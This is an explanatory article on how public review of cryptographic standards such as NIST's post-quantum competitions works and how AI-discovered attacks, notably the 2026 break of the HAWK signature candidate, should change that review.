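# How the review of cryptographic standards should adapt to AI that finds attacks quickly

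## How a cryptographic standard is reviewed

A cryptographic standard is a published specification of a method for protecting data, exact enough that products from different makers can work together. Browsers, banks, phone networks and governments rely on the same few standards, so a flaw in one exposes many systems at once. Standards bodies therefore publish a proposed method years before they approve it and invite anyone to try to break it. In 2026, AI systems began finding, within days, weaknesses that these reviews had missed. Cryptographers now disagree about how the review should change.

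The schemes in dispute are mostly public-key schemes, in which each user publishes one key and keeps a related one private. A key-establishment scheme lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open network. A signature scheme proves who sent or approved a piece of data, such as a software update. A large quantum computer could break the most widely used public-key schemes, including RSA (Moody, 2025, *NIST PQC The Road Ahead*). Post-quantum cryptography is intended to replace them with schemes that run on ordinary computers and that their designers expect to resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers.

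### Why trust rests on failed attacks

A public key contains, in principle, enough information to work out the private key. The scheme is secure if that calculation takes far too long to carry out. Proving outright that it must take that long would require ruling out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of yet, and nobody has done this for any practical public-key scheme.

A cryptographic security proof shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a certain mathematical problem, which is assumed to be hard. In lattice cryptography, the family behind most of the new US post-quantum standards, the problems concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. HQC, a key-establishment scheme now being standardized, relies instead on the difficulty of correcting errors in a random-looking code. A machine-checked proof, written so that a program such as Lean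 can verify every step, removes doubt about the steps but still assumes that the problem is hard.

Security proofs also depend on conditions that may not hold. BIKE, a rival of HQC, meets the strongest definition of security only if the intended receiver almost never fails to decrypt a message, because failures can leak information about the key. For its smallest version, the limit is about one failure in 2^128 messages. Researchers then found a class of weak keys that raised the average rate to at least one in 2^117, about two thousand times the limit (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025, *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*).

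A standards body judges a scheme mainly by its record under cryptanalysis, the study of how to defeat schemes by finding weaknesses in their mathematics. The evidence that a scheme is strong is largely that other people have tried to defeat it and failed. Classic McEliece has an unusually long record. It descends from a 1978 scheme, and Alagic and colleagues attribute most of the confidence in it to that history. The best attacks on it belong to a line of methods that began in 1962, and most of the improvement since then came more than 30 years ago.

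### What counts as a break

Cryptographers express the strength of a scheme as a security level, which is the estimated work of the best known attack, written as a power of two. Lowering the exponent by one halves the work. A level of 2^128 means about 3.4 × 10^38 basic operations. A computer that performed a billion billion operations a second, roughly the pace of the largest supercomputers, would need about eleven trillion years to complete them.

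The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids arguing over exact exponents by sorting schemes into five categories. Breaking a category 1 scheme should be at least as hard as trying every key of AES-128, the standard cipher for two parties who already share a key. Categories 3 and 5 make the same comparison with AES-192 and AES-256, which have longer keys. Categories 2 and 4 instead compare breaking the scheme with finding two inputs that give the same output in a standard hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint.

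A break is an attack that takes less work than the scheme's designers claimed any attack would need. Suppose they claimed 2^128 operations and someone finds an attack that takes 2^100. That is 268 million times less work and the designers' claim is false, but a supercomputer doing 10^18 operations a second would still need about 40,000 years. A practical break is one that someone could carry out against the full scheme with real computers. If the attack took 2^60 operations, the same supercomputer would finish in about a second. News reports often fail to distinguish practical breaks from other breaks, and much of the argument about AI findings depends on which kind a given result is.

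Some new attacks are faster than earlier ones only at large sizes. In an invented example, the old attack on a scheme of size n takes 2^(n/2) operations and a new one takes n^100. At n = 4,096, the new attack is far faster, taking 2^1200 operations against 2^2048. At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^128 operations and the new one 2^800, so nobody would use the new one. The two take equally long near n = 2,200. Theorists would still care about the new attack because it reveals an unsuspected weakness in the underlying problem.

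In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), examined how many quantum operations the attack would need against the smallest versions of two NIST lattice standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the number far above 2^1000, vastly more than already known attacks need. The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements will ever threaten the sizes in use.

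### The stages of a competition

NIST modelled its post-quantum competition on earlier ones for AES and the hash function SHA-3. In August 2016 it asked for comments on draft requirements and evaluation criteria, and in December it issued the final call for submissions. Design teams had until 30 November 2017 to submit. A submitted scheme that NIST has not yet approved is called a candidate, and 69 candidates met the entry requirements.

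Meeting those requirements is little evidence that a scheme is strong. NIST's later competition for signature schemes asked for a written specification, working code, test values and statements about patents, and NIST decided which entries to admit on those items alone. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024) state in *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* that even existing attacks on a submission did not affect whether it was accepted. Each team must summarize the known attacks on its own scheme and estimate the computing resources they would need. The review that follows admission is meant to find new attacks.

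Once NIST posts the submissions online, anyone may attack them. At the end of each round, NIST picks the candidates that go forward and publishes a status report with its reasons. It ranks security first, then speed and the size of keys and messages, then factors such as simplicity and patents. The remaining teams may submit "tweaks", small changes that repair problems or improve performance, and the attackers start again on the revised versions. NIST cut the field from 69 candidates to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020, with seven finalists and eight alternates.

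In July 2022 NIST selected four schemes. It then turned the specifications of three into draft standards, posted the drafts for public comment in August 2023, and published the final standards in August 2024. The three standards are ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The fourth scheme, a signature scheme called Falcon, has taken longer.

In 2022 NIST moved four other key-establishment candidates into an extra, fourth round, because it wanted an algorithm that would remain secure if a single discovery undermined ML-KEM. A published attack broke one of them, SIKE, almost immediately, after it had spent more than four years in the competition. NIST judged Classic McEliece, whose public keys are at least 261,000 bytes, too large for most uses and found limited interest in it. Of the remaining two, BIKE has smaller keys than HQC and messages about a third the size,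 but the analysis of its decryption failures was still changing, and researchers had attacked it on that point during the fourth round. HQC's failure estimates had remained stable throughout. NIST chose HQC in March 2025, which suggests that it gives considerable weight to analysis that has stopped changing.

NIST opened the second competition because two of the three signature schemes it had selected in 2022 rest on closely related lattice problems. It asked for additional schemes, preferably based on different mathematics, and received 50 submissions in June 2023, of which it accepted 40. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* reports that 14 advanced in October 2024 and nine in May 2026. Encryption Consulting reports that HAWK was withdrawn in July 2026 after an attack was disclosed, leaving eight candidates.

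| Stage | Post-quantum call | Additional signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Final call | December 2016 | September 2022 |
| Submission deadline | November 2017 | June 2023 |
| First round | 69 candidates | 40 candidates |
| Second round | 26, from January 2019 | 14, from October 2024 |
| Third round | 15, from July 2020 | 9, from May 2026 |
| Selection | 4 in July 2022; HQC in March 2025 | around 2028 at the earliest |
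| Draft standards | 3 in August 2023 | none yet |
| Final standards | 3 in August 2024 | none yet |

A candidate can stay in a competition after a successful attack. During the first round of the signature competition, researchers published an attack that worked against some parameter sets (the sizes a team chooses for each security level) of SNOVA, a scheme with very small keys. The team changed its parameters, and a new attack followed. Some of the original sets withstood both attacks, and these had the smallest keys. Alagic and colleagues wrote that this history made them doubt SNOVA more than its close relatives. NIST still advanced it, and advanced it again in 2026.

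### Who does the attacking

NIST's staff do some cryptanalysis themselves, but the process depends on outsiders. Most are academics who, as far as the status reports show, receive no fee from NIST. Others belong to rival teams. Ward Beullens, who published the later attack on SNOVA, is a designer of two competing schemes, UOV and MAYO. A designer of QR-UOV attacked another entrant, VOX, that used a similar technique. Rivals have a motive to find flaws and, perhaps more importantly, already know the mathematics.

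Much of this happens on pqc-forum, NIST's public mailing list, where NIST announces its decisions and researchers post attacks, corrections and complaints. In December 2025, Liu asked members on NIST's behalf to keep trying to break the candidate signature schemes and to look for errors in their specifications and security proofs (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu 2025). Liu added that past attacks had helped NIST choose schemes and had corrected mistakes in schemes it later standardized.

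Some posts correct small errors, and others argue about what a standard should require. Six days after NIST released its reasons for choosing HQC, a reader noticed that one speed figure was wrong by a factor of ten, and Dustin Moody of NIST promised a correction the same day, in the thread under Moody's *Ending of the 4th Round* (2025). In October 2025 John Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson, replying to Moody's *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates* (2024), argued that NIST should prefer signature schemes with a stronger property than the call required, one that prevents an attacker from making even a second valid signature on a message the owner has already signed. By May 2026 Mattsson was thanking NIST for adopting that target for general-purpose signatures, though it is hard to tell whether the post influenced NIST.

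The division of labor came up again in the thread under *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). NIST had written that the "relatively novel security assumptions" of HAWK and SQIsign, a scheme built on maps between elliptic curves, needed to be better understood. Another member, Daniel Apon, took this to mean that the international research community would do the work and NIST would judge the results.

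An agency that relies on volunteers to attack candidate schemes cannot decide which schemes they study. In October 2024, sixteen months after the submission deadline, Alagic and colleagues acknowledged that some of the fourteen surviving signature candidates had received "little or no published cryptanalysis" from the wider community. Those schemes had been public for as long as the heavily attacked ones, but they had plainly received less review effort, meaning the skilled human time and computing that people spend trying to break a scheme. NIST's reports record precisely how long each scheme has been public but have no comparable measure of review effort.

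Researchers can post an attack on a candidate straight to the list, since no real system should depend on the scheme yet. If the attack is on a deployed standard, an approved scheme that real systems already rely on, they may instead use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell those affected first and publish after an agreed delay.

Other standards bodies draw on the same public record. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that use these schemes. A research group attached to it is planning guidance on key-establishment schemes that have already had extensive public cryptanalysis, though *PQ KEM Security Considerations* (Sullivan, 2026) stresses that the group would not be approving algorithms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approves standards by its own ballot and has been adding ML-KEM to an encryption standard alongside Classic McEliece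 and FrodoKEM, a lattice scheme that NIST did not select. In Europe, the standards institute ETSI issues recommendations on algorithms, and several governments advise category 3 or above, according to *FIPS 206 Status Update* (Mattsson, 2025).

### What sets the pace

The first post-quantum standards took seven years and eight months from NIST's final call for submissions. Teams had nearly a year to prepare their entries, the public attacked them for about four and a half years, and drafting, comment and publication took another two years. NIST had planned three to five years for the analysis, so the competition ran roughly to schedule.

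The middle stretch is long because people must learn unfamiliar mathematics before they can attack it. FAEST, one of the signature candidates, relies on a technique that its inventors introduced in 2023, the year of the submission deadline, and its security proof is very technical. NIST wants the wider community of cryptographers to understand such a scheme deeply before it commits to one. Revisions add to the delay because each one makes some of the earlier analysis out of date. NIST expects the current round to last about two years, and the four remaining candidates based on systems of quadratic equations in many variables, including SNOVA, will probably need another round after that.

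NIST's capacity also limits the review. The same seventeen people wrote the 2024 report on the signature competition and the 2025 report on HQC and its rivals. Sixteen of them wrote Moody, Alagic and colleagues' *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (2026). They read the attacks, run tests, write the reports and organize the conferences where designers and attackers meet. *Workshops and Timeline*, a page NIST has updated since 2017, lists six of these conferences between 2018 and 2025, and the next is due in 2027.

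There is also a practical reason for caution. Few systems have much crypto-agility, the ability to replace a scheme quickly and without redesign, so a mistake in a published standard is slow to undo. One precaution is a hybrid, which combines two schemes so that an attacker must break both. However, NIST has proposed to disallow RSA and related schemes after 2035, so every year of review leaves one year less to replace them.

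Faster cryptanalysis, by people or machines, could shorten the years of public attack, but it would do less to shorten the work that comes after selection. In March 2025, with HQC already selected, Moody estimated that the final standard would take about two more years. NIST selected Falcon in July 2022, and it still had no public draft more than three years later, when Perlner described the text in *FIPS 206 Status Update* as "basically written, awaiting approval".

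## What AI systems have found in cryptography so far

Cryptographers were applying machine learning to ciphers well before 2026. In the older approach, researchers train a neural network on many encrypted samples and test whether it can recover the key or tell the samples from random data. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) distinguishes this from the approach behind the recent findings, in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, looks for a mathematical flaw in a scheme's published design. The model usually runs as an agent for hours or days, with access to research papers and mathematical software, and writes and runs programs to test its ideas.

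The attack that removed HAWK from NIST's signature competition in July 2026 has had the largest practical consequences of any published result so far.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK hides a very regular lattice, the grid of whole-number points in many dimensions. The private key is a set of short vectors that can be combined to reach every point of the grid. The public key gives only the lengths of those vectors and the angles between them. An attacker has to find vectors that fit those lengths and angles. This is a form of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to work out how two lattices that look different are really the same shape. HAWK was attractive because it signed quickly, its signatures were only 555 bytes, and it needed only whole-number arithmetic. According to Saarinen, many people saw it as a successor to Falcon.

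HAWK passed two rounds of public review and entered the third in May 2026 as the only remaining lattice scheme. NIST called its security assumptions relatively novel and asked for more work on the lattice isomorphism problem "within the specific structure of cyclotomic number fields", the number systems HAWK uses. NIST also noted that earlier attacks on related problems did not seem to work there.

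Several groups were already studying the symmetries of HAWK's hidden lattice. In 2024, Luo and colleagues found one that defeated the original assumption behind HAWK's security proof, and the designers amended the assumption to allow for it. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew one further symmetry could shrink the key-recovery problem to at most half its size, which would halve the exponent in HAWK's security level. They knew of no such symmetry and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security. Pulles was also one of HAWK's designers.

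In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that would have been far more serious. If four mathematical assumptions held, its running time would grow only polynomially with the size of the scheme, so larger keys would give little protection. Saarinen spent two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts building the attack with two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The fourth assumption failed. When Saarinen doubled the size of a toy version, a quantity tied to the running time rose about 360-fold. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged the mistake on 30 June, five days after their paper appeared. *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time* (Saarinen, 2026) later added a machine-checked argument, resting on explicit assumptions, that the running time grows faster than any polynomial.

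That same month Anthropic privately sent HAWK's designers a different attack, which did work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers set several agents running Claude Mythos Preview to work on the scheme together. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking. The agents began with a long literature review. One agent considered the key idea and rejected it as infeasible, and a second then found a way to make it work. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using the model.

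The idea supplied the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles had lacked. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, shows that anyone can compute a second, smaller lattice from the public key, and that the missing symmetry appears as one of its shortest vectors. Existing algorithms can search for that vector, and the method of van Gent and Pulles then turns it into a working private key. Straznickas and Weis, both at Anthropic, credit AI with most of the mathematical discoveries and say they mainly directed, organized and checked the work.

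Anthropic posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list on 28 July 2026, and the HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next day. The Hacker News reports that the team had confirmed the central claim and concluded that the straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would leave HAWK uncompetitive. NIST recorded the withdrawal on its competition page, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.

Accounts differ on how soon outsiders confirmed the result. The Hacker News found no replies in the forum thread when it checked. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Daniel Apon confirmed the attack "within hours". Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor that cites the same thread, reports that the first confirmation came about five hours after the post and the withdrawal about 17 hours after it. These accounts are consistent if The Hacker News checked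 early. HAWK's designers had been able to study the attack since June, so the 17 hours do not measure how long they took to decide.

### What the HAWK estimates mean

| Parameter set | Role | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | practice target for attackers | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | proposed for use | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | proposed for use | 2^288 | 2^182 |

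For HAWK-512, the new figure is about 4.4 trillion times lower than the old one, but a supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second would still need about ten million years. The attack therefore breaks both proposed sizes, though not in practice. Straznickas and Weis did not try to recover a HAWK-512 key.

They did recover two HAWK-256 keys, but the designers had published that size for cryptanalysts to practise on and never proposed it for use. The HAWK-256 estimates are also harder to interpret than the others. The figure of 2^64 comes from Anthropic's announcement, while the paper gives 2^62 falling to 2^38 on one measure and 2^74 falling to 2^52 on another, in each case for a single run of the most computationally demanding step. None of these figures converts directly into running time. If 2^38 were a plain count of operations, one processor core would finish in a minute or two,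 but Anthropic's program takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

The estimates for the larger sizes are deliberately cautious because they rest on what the researchers could prove. Using the rules of thumb in HAWK's specification, Straznickas and Weis put the attack closer to 2^81 steps for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024. The lower figure is uncomfortable because a very large machine could get through 2^81 elementary steps in weeks if it didn't also have to move data in and out of memory. However, neither set of estimates counts memory access, and Anthropic considers both proposed sizes impractical to attack.

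The designers could have restored the security level by roughly doubling the size of the scheme, but HAWK would then have lost its main advantage, its small size. Qtonic Quantum reports an observation from the forum thread that HAWK-1024's public key and signature together were already about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the standard that HAWK was meant to complement. The attack does not work against Falcon or ML-DSA, and it does not show that the lattice isomorphism problem is easy in general. Some other number systems would resist it, but a HAWK rebuilt on one of them would be a new scheme and would need its own review.

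### Seven-round AES and other weakened ciphers

AES encrypts data by repeating a scrambling step called a round, and AES-128 has ten rounds. Cryptographers estimate its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The best attack of its kind on seven rounds dated from 2013.

Another Anthropic researcher asked Mythos Preview to improve on it. The early runs produced only messages that AES was too well studied to yield anything. The researcher sent a few short replies telling the model to look for something worth publishing, and the model produced the key idea about three days later. Refining the attack took a few more days, and the cost was again about $100,000.

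The 2013 attack compares fingerprints of encrypted data with a huge precomputed table, and repeats the comparison for all 256 possible values of one unknown byte. The model devised a fingerprint that does not depend on that byte, so the attacker no longer has to guess it. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Anthropic estimates that this change and other speedups together make the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

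That range describes computing time alone. The attacker must also persuade the victim to encrypt about 2^105 (4 × 10^31) chosen messages under a single key, and the new method does not reduce that number. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* highlights a second version of the attack that balances computing time against data. This version lowers the overall figure from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a six- to sevenfold improvement, which seems the fairer summary. Nobody could run either version in full, so the researchers recovered keys from a miniature AES-like cipher, measured individual parts of the real attack and projected the total from those measurements. The attack does not affect full AES-128, where the best attack on all ten rounds is still only about four times faster than trying every key.

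Some of the follow-up work produced attacks that can be run in practice. LEA is an internationally standardized cipher for low-power devices, with 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic also reports a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, where the best earlier attack needed more than 2^90 decryptions. It reports improvements of less than tenfold in attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. The LEA result is a much bigger advance than the one on AES, but the full cipher that devices use has eleven more rounds than the attack covers.

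Outside Anthropic, Saarinen, a researcher at Tampere University, used AI-assisted experiments to extend a recent attack on McEliece-type schemes. He recovered five private keys from a contest that the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had run until May 2024. Three took about three to six minutes each on a laptop. The hardest challenge solved by the deadline was labelled 83, and the hardest that Saarinen solved was labelled 252. But those labels measure the work of a very crude attack, and his method succeeds only for particular parameters. Classic McEliece uses different ones, and Saarinen estimates that most of the year's attacks of this type would take more than 2^256 operations against it.

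### A benchmark with the failures included

Individual discoveries give little idea of how often a model succeeds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 schemes, most of them unsuccessful entries from four NIST competitions going back to the AES competition. Three of the researchers work at Anthropic.

Each task gives the model a scheme's source code and a precisely defined goal, such as recovering a key, forging a message or finding two inputs with the same hash. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the rules permit. The model must submit a script that carries out the whole attack unaided, and the program runs it again against fresh secrets. If guessing would win a game half the time, the script must win at least 17 of 20 games, which guessing would achieve about once in a thousand attempts.

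This makes grading reliable, but it counts only attacks that finish. A result like the one on seven-round AES, however good, would score nothing.

Cryptanalysts had already published practical breaks for 49 of the schemes. Of the other 142, four had known attacks that run too slowly for the test, and the rest had no published practical breaks. The researchers tried these 142 at full strength and in three weakened versions, with smaller keys or fewer rounds. The hardest version was meant to take between 2^60 and 2^80 operations to break.

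| Share of schemes broken | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already broken | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Weakened: easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Weakened: medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Weakened: hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

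The high scores in the first row are hard to interpret because a model may be recalling a published attack. Fluri and colleagues checked this with AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. An efficient attack on its core was published in May 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. The attack applies when someone misuses the scheme by combining one secret with many different public settings. Four of the six models in this test broke the misused scheme when they could see enough settings, using simpler methods than the published one. None succeeded with 15 or fewer settings, and none rediscovered the stronger published method. This is reasonable evidence of some ability beyond recall, though it comes from a single scheme.

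The last row is less alarming than it looks, because only two of the 14 schemes the models broke at full strength, SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in the design itself. In ten others, the models exploited a correctable programming error in the sample code. In the remaining two, the specification left out a precaution, so a programmer could follow it faithfully and still produce insecure code.

SpoC, an entry in NIST's lightweight encryption competition, skips a scrambling step when a message is empty. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found that this lets an attacker recover the full 128-bit key with two requests. KINDI, a post-quantum key-establishment scheme, omits a computationally intensive check because its designers believed they had proved it unnecessary. The proof was wrong, and Mythos 5 exploited the missing check to recover the private key. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of either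 flaw. Unlike the HAWK attack, both attacks are practical breaks of complete schemes, but neither scheme became a standard.

On the weakened versions, the genuine attacks were mostly textbook methods applied to the easiest setting. At the hardest setting, Mythos 5 found about eight attacks and the other models found roughly one each. Every model also succeeded eight or nine times because the weakening process had accidentally damaged a scheme.

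No model broke SIKE, although the attack that eliminated it has been public since 2022. In most failed attempts on the already broken schemes, the model identified the right weakness but ran out of time trying to turn it into a working program. Longer runs or better programming would therefore probably raise the scores, even if the models' mathematical ability didn't improve.

### The November lattice results

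HAWK was a candidate with an unusual design, but the results Anthropic shared with members of CIRG on 16 November 2026 concern the lattice problems behind NIST's main post-quantum standards.

Lattice schemes use either unstructured lattices or structured ones, which have an algebraic pattern that makes schemes more efficient but may also help attackers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices. Anthropic's quantum attack works on certain structured problems and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that as the lattice grows, the work rises faster than any fixed power of its size but much more slowly than an exponential. Cryptographers had believed that the work needed for a quantum attack on these problems rose far faster than that.

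This is a large change to the theory, but CIRG found no present threat to the standards at their real sizes. The theory should be applied to the standards with caution, partly because they are built from blocks of a fixed size, 256, and their designers reach higher security levels by adding blocks. The attack gains its advantage when the blocks get bigger, and the resources it needs rise steeply as the number of blocks increases. CIRG used AI models to reduce those resources as far as it could before estimating them.

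Some other results are reassuring. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. It also reported findings that strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG regards these results as meaningful evidence in their favor. The weight the failed searches deserve depends on how much effort Anthropic put into them, which the panel does not quantify.

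CIRG also mentions a separate set of recent attacks on structured lattices. These attacks need no quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. More than one laboratory is therefore producing theoretical advances that bear on the standards.

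### How much was acceleration?

Daan van Gent, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on HAWK's symmetries, thinks people had already done most of the work. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, he says that only "one modest step" was missing and that AI helped to find it. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, counts three or four earlier attacks that came very close. He argues that the final step is often easier than finding the right direction, because by then the goal is known. The attack relies on an algorithm that Ducas published in 2023. Saarinen agrees that the HAWK team knew most of the ingredients well.

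Other work from the same week supports them. Leiden University reports that a human, whom it does not name, reached similar results a few days after the announcement. This may refer to *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), which reached a public archive on 30 July, two days after the announcement. Like Anthropic's attack, it reduces HAWK key recovery to a problem in fewer dimensions, but the reduction is smaller. For HAWK-512, the hard part of its attack takes place in 385 dimensions, compared with 257 in Anthropic's and 452 in the designers' security estimate. Two days is very little time to write such a paper from scratch, so Mureau and Pellet-Mary were probably already close to the result.

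Still, the missing step was probably harder to find than it looks in hindsight. About thirteen months before Anthropic contacted the designers, Van Gent and Pulles had stated publicly exactly what an attacker would need, and Pulles had a direct interest in knowing whether it existed. NIST then pointed to the same part of the design. None of the people best placed to find the step did so, yet a model found it in 60 hours under an operator from outside the specialty.

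Even that comparison is not quite fair, because it measures the model's effort in working hours and people's effort in calendar time. Nobody has published how much time people spent searching for the symmetry during those thirteen months, and it may have been a few weeks in total.

Cong Ling, a co-author of the mistaken June paper, reads the episode differently. In a forum message that Saarinen reproduces, Ling wrote that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". Ling had also presented a related result on HAWK at a conference earlier in the year, and wrote that AI had outpaced the group both times. But being outpaced implies that people were already working toward the same result, so AI seems to have accelerated the discovery of the attack on HAWK. The third round was due to last about two years, and with so many groups close to an attack, one of them would probably have found one this strong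 before NIST could approve the scheme.

That description fits the other results less well. Attacks on seven-round AES had not improved in this way since 2013, and nobody has said they were close to finding the new fingerprint. The gain was small, however. SpoC's flaw was simple and broke the scheme completely, yet it had apparently gone unnoticed since the competition, most likely because few people had reason to keep studying an eliminated scheme.

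All of these judgments rest on an incomplete record, because laboratories publish the attacks that succeed and mostly say nothing about those that fail. Anthropic describes the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had found by July and mentions that it had begun to examine other schemes, but it does not list the ones that held up. The $100,000 figure is therefore the cost of a successful run, not the average cost of finding a flaw. If, hypothetically, nine similar attempts had failed for every one that worked, the average would be a million dollars. Some successes may also be missing from the record, since a laboratory that found a serious weakness in a deployed standard would have good reason to keep it quiet.

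CIRG has asked AI laboratories to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic's November statement about unstructured lattices partly meets this request. For now, CryptanalysisBench is the best published source on failed attacks. Its five models found two design flaws among 142 full-strength schemes. That rate is low, but the runs were short and inexpensive, with two attempts per model at each scheme, and nobody knows how many of the 142 have a practical flaw.

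## Four views of how review should change

AI found a serious weakness in HAWK that two rounds of public review had missed, and Anthropic and OpenAI have told the US government about unpublished weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The people debating review mostly accept these facts but disagree about whether the review process failed and, if it did, who should repair it. Four broad answers appeared in 2026, and most people hold more than one.

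### Keep the open competition and add AI to the attackers

Anthropic treats HAWK's failure as evidence that NIST's process works, since an outsider found the flaw before anyone depended on the scheme, and no company had to change a product. The timing was not unusual, as attacks also defeated several candidates during the competition that produced ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack on one of them, SIKE, took an hour on a laptop.

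Anthropic expects AI to become a routine part of cryptographic review. Reviewers would run models on new specifications, and designers would use the models to strengthen their own schemes. The company also says many ciphers in use have had less attention than they deserve.

The cryptographer Matthew Green gives another reason to welcome AI's help in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Public-key cryptography depends on a few mathematical problems that seem hard, and Green thinks too few people have worked on them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. He says this even of RSA, which dates from 1977, and more strongly of lattices and error-correcting codes. If he is right, the whole field has the same lack of review effort that NIST admitted for some signature candidates, and a longer timetable would do little to fix it.

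Green also thinks the timing could hardly be better, because the world is already replacing its public-key cryptography. A flaw found in 2026 can remove a candidate or change a migration plan, while the same flaw found ten years later might force a second migration soon after the first. He makes an exception for the case where AI undermines all the known hard problems, because there would then be nothing to migrate to.

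*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) applies the argument to cryptography in general. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the field's theoretical foundations, writes that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and change in response to it, not just from an absence of attacks. She hopes AI will also help to establish fundamental limits on what it takes to break a system, which would be more direct evidence of strength than a list of failed attempts. She opposes slowing research because people in other countries and laboratories can make the same discoveries. Fortune discloses beside the article that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence.

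The argument is that more attacks during the competition should mean less damage afterwards, as long as people can check the findings and the finders publish them. It rests on three premises: a flaw in a candidate exists whether or not anyone looks for it, attackers will eventually have models as capable as the ones reviewers use, and a flaw does the least damage if someone finds it before approval. These premises are hard to dispute, and most of the disagreement is about whether the findings can be checked and will be published.

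A standards body would have to change little. NIST already accepts attacks from anyone, and Anthropic's announcement proposes no new rules. The most concrete tool available is CryptanalysisBench. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, recommends it as a scaffold for testing candidates before deployment. NIST could ask design teams to run such tests before they submit, or run them itself before each round.

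HAWK supports this view less well than it first appears to, because one company, rather than NIST, chose to have a model examine the scheme and paid for the attack. The episode shows that the process can make good use of such an attack once someone finds it, but a candidate that no laboratory picked could go through all the rounds without facing one.

### Build standards that survive the loss of a scheme

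Anthropic cites SIKE as a case in which reviewers caught a flaw before standardization, but some users had already adopted the scheme by then. Daniel J. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer who helped design Classic McEliece, recalled in an April post that millions of internet sessions had used a protocol that combined SIKE with an older elliptic-curve scheme. When SIKE was broken, only the older scheme kept those sessions from immediate exposure. Two days earlier, Bernstein (2026) had explained that users add a post-quantum layer to limit the damage from quantum computers and keep the old layer to limit the damage if the new one fails.

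He develops the argument in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), which he published four weeks before Anthropic announced the HAWK attack and which isn't about AI. He argues that reviewers are certain to miss some problems before deployment, so users need protection that works even when review has failed, as a seatbelt works when a driver has made a mistake.

The essay answers a supporter of using ML-KEM without an older layer. That person had written that no known cryptanalysis uses the structure of ML-KEM's lattices to do better than general lattice attacks. Bernstein objects that each qualification in the sentence excludes a kind of failure that has already happened:

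- "Cryptanalysis" excludes faulty software. The reference software for ML-KEM has gone through three rounds of emergency repairs because its running time could leak secrets.
- The focus on lattice structure excludes gaps in security proofs. Bernstein exploited a gap of this kind in FrodoKEM. If people sent about a trillion messages to one key, a large but feasible attack could read one of them. The designers then revised the scheme.
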